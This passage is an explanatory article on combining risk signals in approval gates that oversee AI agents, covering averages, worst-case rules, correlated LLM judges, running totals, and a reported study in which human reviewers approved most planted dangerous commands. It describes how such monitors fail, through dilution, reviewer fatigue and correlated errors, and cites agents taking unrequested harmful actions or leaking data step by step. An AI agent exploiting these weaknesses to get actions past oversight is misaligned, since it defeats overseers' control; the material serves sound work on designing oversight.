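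The equivalence fails once a skill has enough lower-severity findings. A skill with 11 medium findings would score 11,000 and rank as worse than a skill with one high finding. Less extreme weights fail at lower counts. Zhu and colleagues compared 1,703 pairs of versions and found that equal weights reversed the intended order in 107 pairs and tied 303. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 reversed 13 and tied 66. Zhu and colleagues present the strict priority as a design choice, not a measurement of how much worse a high finding is.

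Counts suit this method because they change in whole steps. Signals between 0 and 1 can differ by any amount, so no fixed weights reproduce a lexicographic order for every pair of actions. With weights of 10,000 for privacy and 10 for financial harm, a privacy difference of 0.0005 adds 5 points and a financial difference of 0.6 adds 6, so financial harm decides the result. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) shows that sufficiently unequal weights give the lexicographic result for any two decisions, but how unequal they must be depends on the decisions. For a gate, this failure may be useful because it stops a negligible difference in privacy from deciding the result.

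### Between the average and the worst

The ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988, lets a designer choose how far a severe signal should dominate. It sorts an action's signals from highest to lowest and gives a weight to each position:

score = v₁ × highest + v₂ × second + v₃ × lowest, where v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 1.

Equal weights give the ordinary average, and weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the maximum. The earlier email of payment records to an outside address had signals of 0.95, 0.15 and 0.10. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give it a score of 0.625, compared with 0.40 for the average, so it crosses a threshold of 0.6.

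The power mean can also range from the average to the maximum, but position weights are easier to interpret. A weight of 0.6 on the highest signal means that any signal at its maximum can reach a threshold of 0.6 alone. With an ordinary weighted average, only one signal can reach that threshold alone.

A simpler version has a single setting, λ, between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − λ) × maximum + λ × average.

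When λ is 0, the blend is the worst-case rule, and when λ is 1, it is the average. The payment records go to a person as long as λ is no more than about 0.64. Gan and colleagues describe a similar formula for sustainability, where low scores are bad, so it uses the minimum. They recommend such combined methods when nothing can fully make up for some losses.

An ordered weighted average sorts the signals without keeping track of which criterion each one came from. It therefore treats 0.95 for privacy the same as 0.95 for operational harm, and it can't account for two particular risks being more dangerous together. The Choquet integral can distinguish between criteria and account for such pairs, and it includes the weighted average and the ordered weighted average as special cases.

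### Prices and prohibitions

Some duties should not be traded off against other considerations. If the law forbids the firm to disclose a patient's records without consent, neither saving $1 million nor a low risk of disruption makes the disclosure lawful. A legal ban is therefore better treated as a separate yes-or-no condition. The Government Analysis Function allows for this within compensatory methods, since analysts can set absolute minimums and remove options that fail them before scoring.

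Refusing every trade-off also has drawbacks. A firm that put privacy strictly ahead of money would pay any price to use the transfer service instead of the upload page, just to lower one signal by 0.01. Almost every useful email carries some privacy risk, so a gate that allowed none would stop most of the agent's work. The Government Analysis Function warns against restricting the acceptable range unnecessarily. A limit is easiest to defend when a law or contract already sets it. If a team sets a limit only because it is uncomfortable putting a price on privacy, the limit still implies a price that nobody has examined.

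A team may not need to agree on the exact weights. Morton advises varying them to see whether a disagreement changes the result. If financial and operational harm share the remaining weight equally, the upload page has the lowest average of the three plans for any privacy weight between about 8% and 98%. Two managers who disagree about whether privacy deserves 30% or 70% would both choose the upload page.

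## When is adding or averaging risks correct?

Even when managers agree on every weight, the right formula depends on what the signals measure. Suppose three checkers each return a figure for the harm from the email of payment records. If the figures describe three different harms, such as a privacy claim, a bank fee and a day of lost work, the gate should add them, because the email could cause all three. If they are three estimates of the same harm, adding them would count it three times, so an average is the better summary. The figures could be identical in both cases, so someone has to specify which case applies.

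### Different harms add up

If an action could cause several harms, its expected loss is the sum of each harm's probability times its size. Suppose the email has a 2% chance of causing a $1,000,000 privacy loss, a 10% chance of a $5,000 financial loss and a 5% chance of a $10,000 disruption. The expected losses are $20,000, $500 and $500, so the total is $21,000 and the average is $7,000. If the firm requires a person to review every action with a total above $15,000, a person must review the email. As with ratings, a gate that uses the average makes the same decision if its limit is also divided by three, to $5,000.

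Expected losses can be added even when one failure makes another more likely. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding how closely to check each action of an agent, relies on this standard result. The probabilistic sum, by contrast, requires the harms to be independent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives a formula for a single harm that multiplies its probability, its severity and the number of assets or people exposed. It says that a complete treatment would sum the expected harm over all relevant scenarios.

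Expected loss can also be used to set the limit. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, the agent should ask whenever that chance is above 1%, where the expected loss passes $50. This assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions, a review prevents half as much loss, so the limit should be $100. Few reviews cost close to $15,000, a figure used here only to keep the arithmetic simple.

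The total is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the chance of the privacy loss is estimated at 0.2% instead of 2%, the total falls to $3,000 and the agent sends the email without approval.

### How capped ratings cause dilution

Suppose the gate converts each expected loss to a rating by dividing it by $10,000, and caps ratings at 1. The $5,000 limit on the average becomes 0.5. Without the cap, the email's ratings are 2.0, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.70, so a person reviews it. With the cap, the first rating drops to 1 and the average to 0.37, so the email goes out without review. An action with three expected losses of $6,000 each averages 0.6 and goes to a person, although its total of $18,000 is less than the email's $21,000.

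With the cap, the email would still average 0.37 even if the possible privacy loss were $1 billion. When losses are added in dollars, mild risks can't offset a severe one, because no loss is negative and so the total is at least as large as the largest loss. Dilution therefore comes from converting losses to capped ratings, not from adding or averaging itself.

Published formulas compress losses in more than one way. *CASEL* scores the consequence of an error by multiplying a base severity for the tool by a factor for scale, such as the amount of money, and capping the result at 1. If the base severity is 0.5, a factor of 2 reaches the cap, and a larger payment scores no higher. The cap hides differences between very large losses, but mild signals can't dilute the result because each action has only one consequence score.

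Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use a logarithm to rate the value of steps in a company's purchasing process. If the largest value in the records is 1,000,000, a step worth 1,000 scores 0.50 and one worth 1,000,000 scores 1. Unlike a cap, a logarithm keeps the order of the values, so a threshold on that rating alone still works. A second score can change that order because it gives 60% of the weight to the value rating and 40% to whether the step is an exception, such as changing the terms of payment. An exception worth 1,000 would score 0.70, but a routine step worth 1,000,000 would score only 0.60 (calculated from the published formula, with an assumed maximum). Pal and Bhattacharya use this second score to summarize risk, while their gate tests value separately.

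### Ten losses of $2,000

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but ignores every loss except the largest. This hardly matters for the email, because one harm accounts for $20,000 of the $21,000. But suppose an action could cause ten separate harms, each with an expected loss of $2,000. The total is $20,000, but the maximum is only $2,000, so the action ranks below one with a single expected loss of $5,000. Lowering the limit on the maximum to $2,000 would stop the action, but it would also stop every action whose only risk is an expected loss of $2,000.

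With ten harms, the total can be anywhere from one to ten times the maximum, so the maximum is a good substitute for the total only when one harm dominates. A limit on the average also has to change with the number of signals. The ten harms average $2,000, so a gate that kept the $5,000 limit chosen for three signals would let the action run. The matching limit for ten signals is $1,500.

### Several readings of one hazard

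Suppose three checkers estimate how many customers appear in a badly formatted spreadsheet, and return 3,600, 4,100 and 4,300. The sum, 12,000, counts the same customers three times. The average, 4,000, is likely to be closer to the truth than a typical single estimate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each checker's errors have a standard deviation of 600 and are independent of the others', the average has a standard deviation of 600 ÷ √3, or about 350. The maximum tends to be too high, which leads to false alarms. Averaging can't remove an error that all the checkers share. If the file has a hidden sheet of customers that none of them opens, all three estimates and their average will be too low.

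Averaging suits estimates of a quantity, but it moves the estimate too little when combining independent clues about whether a hazard exists. Suppose 1% of a certain kind of email is harmful, and each of two checkers flags harmful emails ten times as often as harmless ones. One flag raises the chance of harm from 1% to about 9%. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, a second flag raises it to about 50%, while averaging two ratings of 9% would leave it at 9%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches a similar result for forecasters, with each independent expert keeping the full weight they would have alone.

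### Combining p-values

Statisticians have several ways to combine such clues. A p-value is the probability that a harmless case would produce a reading at least as extreme as the one observed, so a small p-value is evidence of a problem. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2:

−2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, this number follows a known distribution, chi-square with 2n degrees of freedom, from which the combined p-value can be read. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, so it resembles a worst-case rule. The combined value is

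1 − (1 − smallest p)ⁿ,

which allows for the fact that a larger number of tests makes a small p-value more likely by chance.

Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. With equal weights, it adds the z-scores and divides the sum by the square root of their number. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses this method to merge several noisy indicators of disease in one region.

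*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) points out that a plain average of p-values is not a valid p-value. Doubling the average makes it valid regardless of how the tests depend on each other, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024). The table applies the four methods to two invented sets of readings.

| Method | Three weak clues (0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | One strong clue (0.01, 0.50, 0.60) |
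|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Stouffer | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Tippett | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Twice the average | 0.20 | 0.74 |

At the customary cutoff of 0.05, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods raise an alarm only for the three weak clues, and Tippett's method only for the strong one. Twice the average is too conservative to raise an alarm in either case.

In *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) recommend Fisher's method when the measurements are positive numbers that get larger if something is wrong. They consider Tippett's method very difficult to justify in practice, because their proof that it is optimal assumes an odd link between the tests. However, every test in their simulations had a real effect to find, which favors methods that use all the evidence.

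### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares two ways to detect an effect that is present in only some readings. One test adds the squares of all the readings, and the other takes the largest. The results apply as the number of readings becomes very large, but 10,000 readings can serve as a rough illustration. Adding the squares is then close to the best possible method when roughly 100 or more readings have an effect, and taking the largest is best when about ten or fewer do.

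If only one reading among 10,000 is affected, the effect must be around ten standard deviations for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about 4.3 for the maximum. Both figures come from the paper's growth rates, which leave out constants. The sum does worse because it also adds the random variation in the other 9,999 readings.

Between these two cases, both tests can miss effects that a third method, higher criticism, would find. It counts how many readings exceed each of many cutoffs, compares each count with the number expected by chance, and uses the largest excess. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that the method works even when the number and size of the effects are not known in advance.

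These results apply better to searching a day's log of agent actions than to a gate with ten signals. With ten readings, the same growth rates would put the sum of squares slightly ahead even for a single effect, which mainly shows that the rates are unreliable for such small numbers. The tests also only assess whether anything is wrong, so a gate still has to multiply the probability of a problem by the size of the possible loss.

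### Counting the same evidence twice

If one model produced all three readings of 0.10 in the table by answering nearly the same prompt three times, the evidence is still worth about 0.10, but Fisher's method would give 0.03. Averaging the readings still gives 0.10, although the team may trust that result too much. Overlap can be less obvious. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes networks in which an observation returns to its source as part of someone else's estimate and is counted again. The same happens in a gate when a language model reads another checker's report before giving its own rating.

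A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ and can never pass it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right almost always.

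Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors were so similar that the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the original three was still slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven.

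A panel can still be useful. Together, the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge, though Kohli's best judge matched or beat the panel. None of these studies tested models on rating the risk of an agent's actions, so a team would have to measure the correlation between its own checkers.

Expected losses can be added even when the risks are correlated, but the sum is too high if two signals count the same cost. For example, if the $1,000,000 privacy loss consists of compensation to customers, and the financial checker's estimate includes the same compensation, the sum is $40,000 when the expected loss is only $20,000. Assigning each cost to only one signal prevents this.

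### Scores that grow with the list

An agent's total risk should rise when it gains a new way to do harm. But adding risks is misleading if each item adds points that don't correspond to a loss, which *Recursive Governance* calls the dominance problem. In its example, an indexing program has 60 read-only tools worth half a point each, and plain addition gives the program a total of 32 points, enough to rank it near the top tier.

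To solve this, the paper caps the tool points at 20 and gives them 40% of the weight. The rest goes to the agent's impact multiplied by its autonomy. The indexer then scores 9.2, in the lowest tier. But an irreversible tool, such as one that wires money, is worth five points, so four of them also reach the cap. An agent with 40 ways to wire money gets the same tool points as one with 40 ways to search internal data (calculated from the published weights), so the impact rating has to reflect the difference in risk.

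Estimates of real losses would not need a cap. If each read-only tool had an expected loss of $2 a month, 60 of them would add up to $120, far less than the $5,000 expected from a single payment tool. With the paper's points, however, ten internal search tools count as much as one wire-transfer tool.

Combined probabilities also grow with the number of skills. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, note that the chance of at least one skill causing a violation approaches 1 as skills are added. With 50 independent skills at 2% each, it is 64%. If the 2% estimates are correct, the 64% is too, and the growth isn't necessarily a fault. Leshin and colleagues replace this probability with a type of average weighted by how often the agent uses each skill, which again lets harmless skills dilute a dangerous one. If one skill has a 90% risk but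 accounts for only one call in 100, and the others are harmless, their formula gives the agent a score of about 2%.

Another option is to discount signals that fire all the time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated attacks on a large company's computer systems and combined the alerts about each person or device with the probabilistic sum. With a mild discount for frequent alerts, the system found 10% of the attacks before it passed ten false alarms a day. A stronger discount, which cut a rule that fires 90 times a day to a tenth of its weight, raised this to 49%. With the same tuned rules, combining alerts beat ranking them one by one, by 63% to 52%. But the simulation assumes ideal logging, and on a real set of login records Canale's systems found the attackers within that limit only once. Like an anomaly detector, such a discount could overlook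 a leak that happens every hour.

### Losses that a firm can't absorb

A 0.01% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10,000. A firm worth $20 million would survive losing $10,000 but not $100 million. If its agent took 1,000 independent actions, each with that 0.01% risk, the chance of bankruptcy would be almost 10%. Expected loss is an average over many outcomes, so it is little help to a firm that a single bad outcome would bankrupt.

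*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) handles irreversible actions separately. Its rule escalates an action to a person if the agent's confidence is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost is above a spending limit. The list includes sending emails, so the rule, taken literally, would require approval even for a lunch invitation. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily ruinous, and a reversible shutdown could still bankrupt a firm that depends on daily sales. A separate limit on the largest plausible loss would address ruin more directly.

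In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the better rule depended on whether the goal was to reduce average harm or severe failures. They gave several rules the same computing budget for checks. Ranking actions by probability times consequence led to a severe failure in 5.8% of task runs and an average total harm of 0.120. Ranking by consequence alone reduced severe failures to 4.4% of runs but raised average harm to 0.136. A team that mainly fears disasters might prefer the second rule, though these results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how well each type of check works.

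### Small harms over many actions

Suppose a firm lets its agent share up to 50 customer records per email without review, and the agent sends a contractor 40 new records every working day. Each email passes, but after 100 days the contractor has 4,000 records. To catch this, the gate needs a running total for each recipient that includes the proposed email. With a limit of 500 records, the thirteenth email would go to a person.

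Harmless-looking steps can also combine into a single leak. In an example from *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a private certificate, copies one field into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. The paper's method keeps a ledger of harm for the whole task. The paper compares this method with a gate tuned to limit harmful events per step. On recorded runs of two models, that gate met its target because the harmless steps lowered the rate. But at three of the four settings shown, harm occurred in 13% to 23% of runs, as often as with no gate. The ledger records whether a leak occurred but not how much leaked, so it would need to count records to catch the contractor's growing collection.

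There is also evidence against running totals. When Zhang and colleagues gave each task a risk budget, severe failures rose from 7.0% to 11.8% of runs with the same amount of computing. Once a task reached its budget, the gate used its checks on late, low-risk actions. But in that simulation each failure did separate harm, so earlier losses didn't make the next action worse. A running total is more useful when they do, for example because a penalty starts at 500 records or because scattered details together identify a person. It should therefore track a specific quantity, such as records per recipient, rather than a general risk score.

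An agent's unreviewed errors can also spread to later actions, as in the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In its example, when the expected harm of one action is a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. If errors did not spread, the cheapest policy would be to review none.

How long the total lasts also matters. Canale's risk scores halve every six hours, which helps detect bursts of suspicious activity and stops old alerts from piling up. But if a leak recurred every Friday, its score would start from almost zero each week. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that harm can develop over several sessions without any single event revealing it. The count of disclosed records therefore has to outlast the session and cover every agent that can write to the same contractor.

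## What does a worst-case rule cost?

A team that can't express its risks in dollars can still use a worst-case rule, but each added checker makes unnecessary approval requests more likely. Every checker sometimes rates a harmless action too high, and under a worst-case rule one such mistake is enough to send the action to a person.

### Ten signals that each err 2% of the time

Suppose a gate has ten signals, and each one wrongly reaches its limit on 2% of harmless actions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm on a harmless action is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, so the gate sends about 18% of harmless actions to a person. The share would be about 10% with five such signals and 33% with 20. In a batch of 1,000 actions that includes ten harmful ones, ten signals cause about 181 needless escalations. Even if the gate also escalates all ten harmful actions, only about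 one in 19 escalated actions is harmful.

The combined false-alarm rate would be 2% if the ten signals always erred on the same actions and 20% if no two ever did, so the 18% for independent errors is close to the upper limit. A gate whose checkers are similar language models would probably have a rate below 18%, because such models tend to make the same mistakes. It would also provide less protection, because the models would tend to miss the same harmful actions. The 18% figure also assumes that every signal can err on every action, but a payment checker will seldom react to a file search.

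To keep the total share of harmless actions flagged at 2%, each of ten independent signals may flag only about 0.2% of them, so each signal needs stronger evidence to reach its limit. Suppose a checker's ratings of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and its ratings of harmful ones follow the same curve moved up by three standard deviations. A limit that flags 2% of harmless actions then misses 17% of harmful ones, while a limit that flags 0.2% misses 45%.

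### Why the highest rating tends to be too high

Even if every checker is right on average, the highest of their ratings is too high on average, because it usually comes from a checker that happened to err upward. A worst-case rule uses that rating and discards the ones that erred downward.

Suppose an action deserves 0.40 on all ten signals, and each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest rating averages about 0.55, and with a threshold of 0.6, the gate sends 21% of such actions to a person. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.20, the highest rating averages 0.71 and the gate sends 82% of them. The average of the ten ratings stays close to 0.40 in both cases and reaches 0.6 less than 0.1% of the time.

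The bias is small when one signal clearly stands out. The email of payment records has signals of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.15, so a random error of 0.10 will almost never change which is highest. The bias is larger for the billing change, which has 0.55 on all three. With the same error, its highest rating averages 0.63, and the gate would stop it about two times in three. Noise can thus make a worst-case rule stop a combination of moderate risks that it would otherwise let through, but this happens by chance, so the same action might be allowed the next day.

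### Europe's lakes and rivers

The European Union has long experience with a worst-case rule. Its Water Framework Directive, a law from 2000, requires member states to grade lakes, rivers and coastal waters as high, good, moderate, poor or bad, and to restore any that fall below good. Biologists rate several elements of each water body, such as algae, plants, invertebrates and fish. The European Commission's guidance recommends giving the whole water body the grade of its worst element, known as "one out, all out". The rule is a precaution, because damage to one element can indicate a problem in the whole ecosystem. Grading a lake too low can waste money on restoration, while grading it too high can leave damage unrestored.

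Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, a report for Britain's Environment Agency, calculated how the chance of a false alarm under this rule grows with the number of elements. Most assessments require 95% confidence before a water body fails, so an element exactly on the border between good and moderate has a 5% chance of failing by accident. If a water body is on the border for every element and the errors are independent, its chance of failing rises to 9.8% with two elements, 14.3% with three, 18.5% with four and 22.6% with five.

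Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each element. To keep the overall risk at 5% with five elements, they would count an element as failing only at 99% confidence. Tony Warn, who managed water quality policy at the agency, objected that nothing would then stop officials from adding pristine elements to weaken the test on the polluted one. The same objection applies to a gate. If a team adds checkers for harms that an email can't cause and requires stronger evidence from every checker to compensate, a privacy leak becomes harder to catch, as it would if the gate averaged the checkers' scores.

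Ellis saw considerable merit in a simpler policy of choosing two or three elements carefully, testing each at 95% confidence, and accepting an overall risk of 10% to 15% for borderline water bodies. Few real water bodies would be exactly borderline on every element.

The report also describes an alternative that pools the evidence with Stouffer's method. On five lakes with four elements each, pooling gave two lakes a better grade. The other three kept the same grade, but confidence that each deserved at least that grade rose from between 20% and 55% under the worst-case rule to above 99% with pooling. Some of the inputs were estimates.

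The officials who discussed these results in January 2007 nevertheless preferred the worst-case rule. Pooling assumes that all the elements respond to the same problem, but the officials thought the elements almost always respond to somewhat different problems. They also agreed that an agency should choose its rule before it sees the data. Otherwise, someone could apply the worst-case rule first and turn to pooling only if no element failed.

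There are two ways to apply the worst-case rule when grades are uncertain. Suppose each of two elements leaves a 20% chance that a lake is moderate or better. The Environment Agency's version uses the lower of the two chances, 20%, which is too high to grade the lake poor. Another version multiplies them to get 4%, which is low enough to grade it poor. Similarly, if two independent checkers in a gate each give an 80% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 96%. A gate that requires 95% certainty from a single checker would still let the action run.

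### Four rules on ten Polish lakes

*Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) compared worst-case rules with averages on ten lakes in Poland. Each lake had grades for five elements. Two of the rules gave the lake the grade of its worst element, either with or without the invertebrates, whose grades the researchers trusted least. Two others averaged the grades, either with equal weights or with 10% for invertebrates and 22.5% for each other element. The table shows how many lakes received each overall grade.

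| Rule | Good | Moderate | Poor | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst element | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Worst element, without invertebrates | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, all ten lakes needed restoration. Under the plain average, nine of them got a better grade and two no longer needed restoration, though the better grades were not necessarily more accurate. In one of the two, Lake Kiełpińskie, high ratings for fish and phytoplankton (floating algae) offset moderate ratings for plants and invertebrates.

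A small change in weights can change a lake's overall grade. In Lake Dąbrowa Mała, phytoplankton and invertebrates were both graded poor. On a scale from 1 (high) to 5 (bad), the lake's plain average is 2.6, which rounds to moderate, and its weighted average is 2.4, which rounds to good (calculated from the published grades). The researchers had reduced the weight for invertebrates because the data were uncertain, not because invertebrates matter less.

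To test how noise affects each rule, Moe and colleagues simulated 10,000 new measurements of every element in every lake and counted how often the grades changed. They repeated this with two and three times as much random error. Ratings close to a border were unstable even without the extra error. In Lake Zarybinek, for example, the phytoplankton rating was 0.39 and the border between poor and moderate was 0.40, so the simulated grade was wrong more than 40% of the time.

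The total number of wrong grades for whole lakes did not differ significantly between the four rules, but the direction of the errors did. The worst-case rule gave significantly more grades that were too low than either average did, and the plain average gave significantly more that were too high. As the noise increased, errors rose significantly under the worst-case rules but not under the averages. Taking the maximum of noisy damage estimates overstates damage, and so lowers the grade, just as taking the maximum of noisy risk scores overstates risk.

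In this study, a wrong grade is one that differs from the grade the same rule gave to the original measurements. The results therefore show how stable each rule is, not how often it grades a lake correctly, since a rule that called every lake good would be perfectly stable. Some outside evidence suggests that the worst-case rule is too strict. It graded Estonia's two largest lakes as moderate when experts judged them good, though the expert judgments were more subjective.

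The Commission's guidance allows officials to leave out the element with the noisiest data. Moe and colleagues warn that this element may be the one that most needs protection, and that officials may eventually stop monitoring it. A team that turns off its noisiest checker takes a similar risk. The researchers don't recommend a single rule, but they want the Commission to consider alternatives to the worst-case rule in its guidance.

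A worst-case rule can also miss problems. Under the same directive, a river or lake fails its chemical test if any priority substance exceeds its limit. In *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters*, Loga and Przeździecki (2021) analyzed Polish monitoring data on 45 chemical indicators from 2016 to 2018. They estimate that the result may be wrong for about 25% of the rivers and 30% of the lakes that passed, and for 20% of those that failed.

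Many of the concentrations were too low to measure accurately. The official method records each of these as half the lowest level a laboratory can measure reliably, so they all look identical. Loga and Przeździecki changed the calculation because this made some passes look certain when they were not. A checker that returns the same low score whenever it finds nothing can create the same false confidence.

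### One security level or three

US federal agencies use a worst-case rule to decide how strongly to protect their computer systems. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, an agency rates the possible impact of a security failure as low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It rates confidentiality low, for example, if a leak would probably have only a limited adverse effect. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings, known as the high water mark. A single high rating therefore makes it a high-impact system, and the agency chooses its safeguards accordingly.

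A public website that issues flood warnings holds no secrets but has to stay online in a storm, so it might rate low for confidentiality and high for availability. The high water mark makes it a high-impact system, so its initial list of safeguards includes strong confidentiality protections that it doesn't need. The agency can then tailor the list to the system.

National security systems follow a different standard, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). It rejects the high water mark, keeps the three levels separate, and states which of the three objectives each safeguard serves. A system like the flood website would start with the strongest measures for staying online and only basic ones for secrecy. According to CNSS, separate levels make the choice of safeguards more specific and reduce the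 need for tailoring afterward. CNSS takes this approach even though it assumes that insiders are a danger and that sophisticated attackers may already be inside its systems.

The high water mark is simpler because it needs only three lists of safeguards, while separate levels for the three objectives can combine in 27 ways. It also avoids giving any objective too little protection, if the ratings are right. But one mistaken "high" raises the requirements for the entire system, not just for one objective as it would with separate levels.

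Keeping a gate's signals separate doesn't prevent false alarms, because the gate still has to reach one decision on each action, but it can make them easier to resolve. If only the privacy signal is high, the gate can refer the question of the recipient to a privacy specialist or require the agent to remove the names from the file, and nobody has to check the payment or the server settings.

### When reviewers stop noticing

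Needless escalations take up reviewers' time and can also lead them to miss dangerous requests, because people who see many harmless requests may start approving them by habit. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people catch dangerous commands in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

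The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and stopped only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone (calculated from the published counts).

People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

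Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. People may be more careful when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, so the 5% figure may come from a small group. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If reviewers tire this quickly, a gate that escalates more actions can stop fewer harmful ones. In the earlier batch of 1,000 actions, a threshold of 0.7 escalated six harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.4 escalated nine and 150. Suppose one person reviews every escalated action in random order, stopping 17% of the harmful ones among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. That reviewer stops an average of 1.0 harmful action at the higher threshold and 0.8 at the lower one. If four people share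 the longer queue, each sees about 40 prompts and together they stop an average of 1.5 of the nine harmful actions, which is more than at the higher threshold but still lets most of them through.

Data from ordinary use also suggest that the number of prompts matters. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but approve nearly all permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the difference doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

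Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

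### When the extra reviews are worth it

The main argument for a worst-case rule is that a severe miss can cost far more than many needless reviews. Suppose a review costs $50 and a team with ten signals is choosing between the 2% and 0.2% limits. The 2% limits cause about 160 more needless reviews per 1,000 actions, which adds $8 per action. In the bell-curve example, they also catch about 28 more of every 100 harmful actions.

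If a harmful action costs $1 million and reviewers always stop it, the looser limits are worth their extra cost when more than about one action in 35,000 is harmful. If reviewers stop only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, that threshold rises to about one in 5,000. If a harmful action costs $5,000, the threshold is about one in 175, even with perfect reviewers. A worst-case rule with loose limits therefore makes most sense for rare disasters, as long as reviewers remain attentive.

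The limits don't have to be equally strict. A team can decide what percentage of harmless actions it is willing to escalate and divide that among the signals. For example, it could let the privacy and payment signals each wrongly flag 0.8% of harmless actions, and the other eight signals 0.05% each. These rates add up to 2%, so at most 2% of harmless actions would be escalated, however the errors are related. In the bell-curve example, the privacy and payment signals would each miss 28% of harmful actions instead of 45%, while the others would each miss 61%. A limit with a 0.05% error rate is hard to set without a long record of harmless actions, because it should produce only one false alarm in 2,000.

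An automated reviewer can also screen the actions that a worst-case rule flags, so people have fewer to review. The automated check in Anthropic's study was not affected by fatigue, but it missed 11% of the planted commands. If an automated reviewer approves a harmful action by mistake, no person will see it.

More accurate checkers can reduce both kinds of error. At the 2007 meeting, some officials wanted to accept weaker evidence when monitoring was too noisy to prove that a lake was polluted. Others replied that the noise was a reason to improve the monitoring. In the bell-curve example, halving a checker's random error while keeping its false alarms at 0.2% would cut its misses from 45% to about 0.1%. Real errors rarely fit a bell curve that well. A checker that doesn't recognize a type of attack will also miss it no matter how consistent its ratings are.

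## How can a veto and a combined score work together?

A gate can apply both a worst-case rule and an average, and escalate an action if either one reaches its threshold. With a limit Lᵢ on each signal sᵢ, and a threshold T for the weighted average, the gate escalates an action when

sᵢ ≥ Lᵢ for any signal, or w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T.

The accounting agent's email of payment records has signals of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.15, and the agent's change to the billing system has 0.55 on all three. An equal-weight average with a threshold of 0.5 stops the billing change but not the email, which averages 0.40. Adding a veto when any signal exceeds 0.8 stops the email as well.

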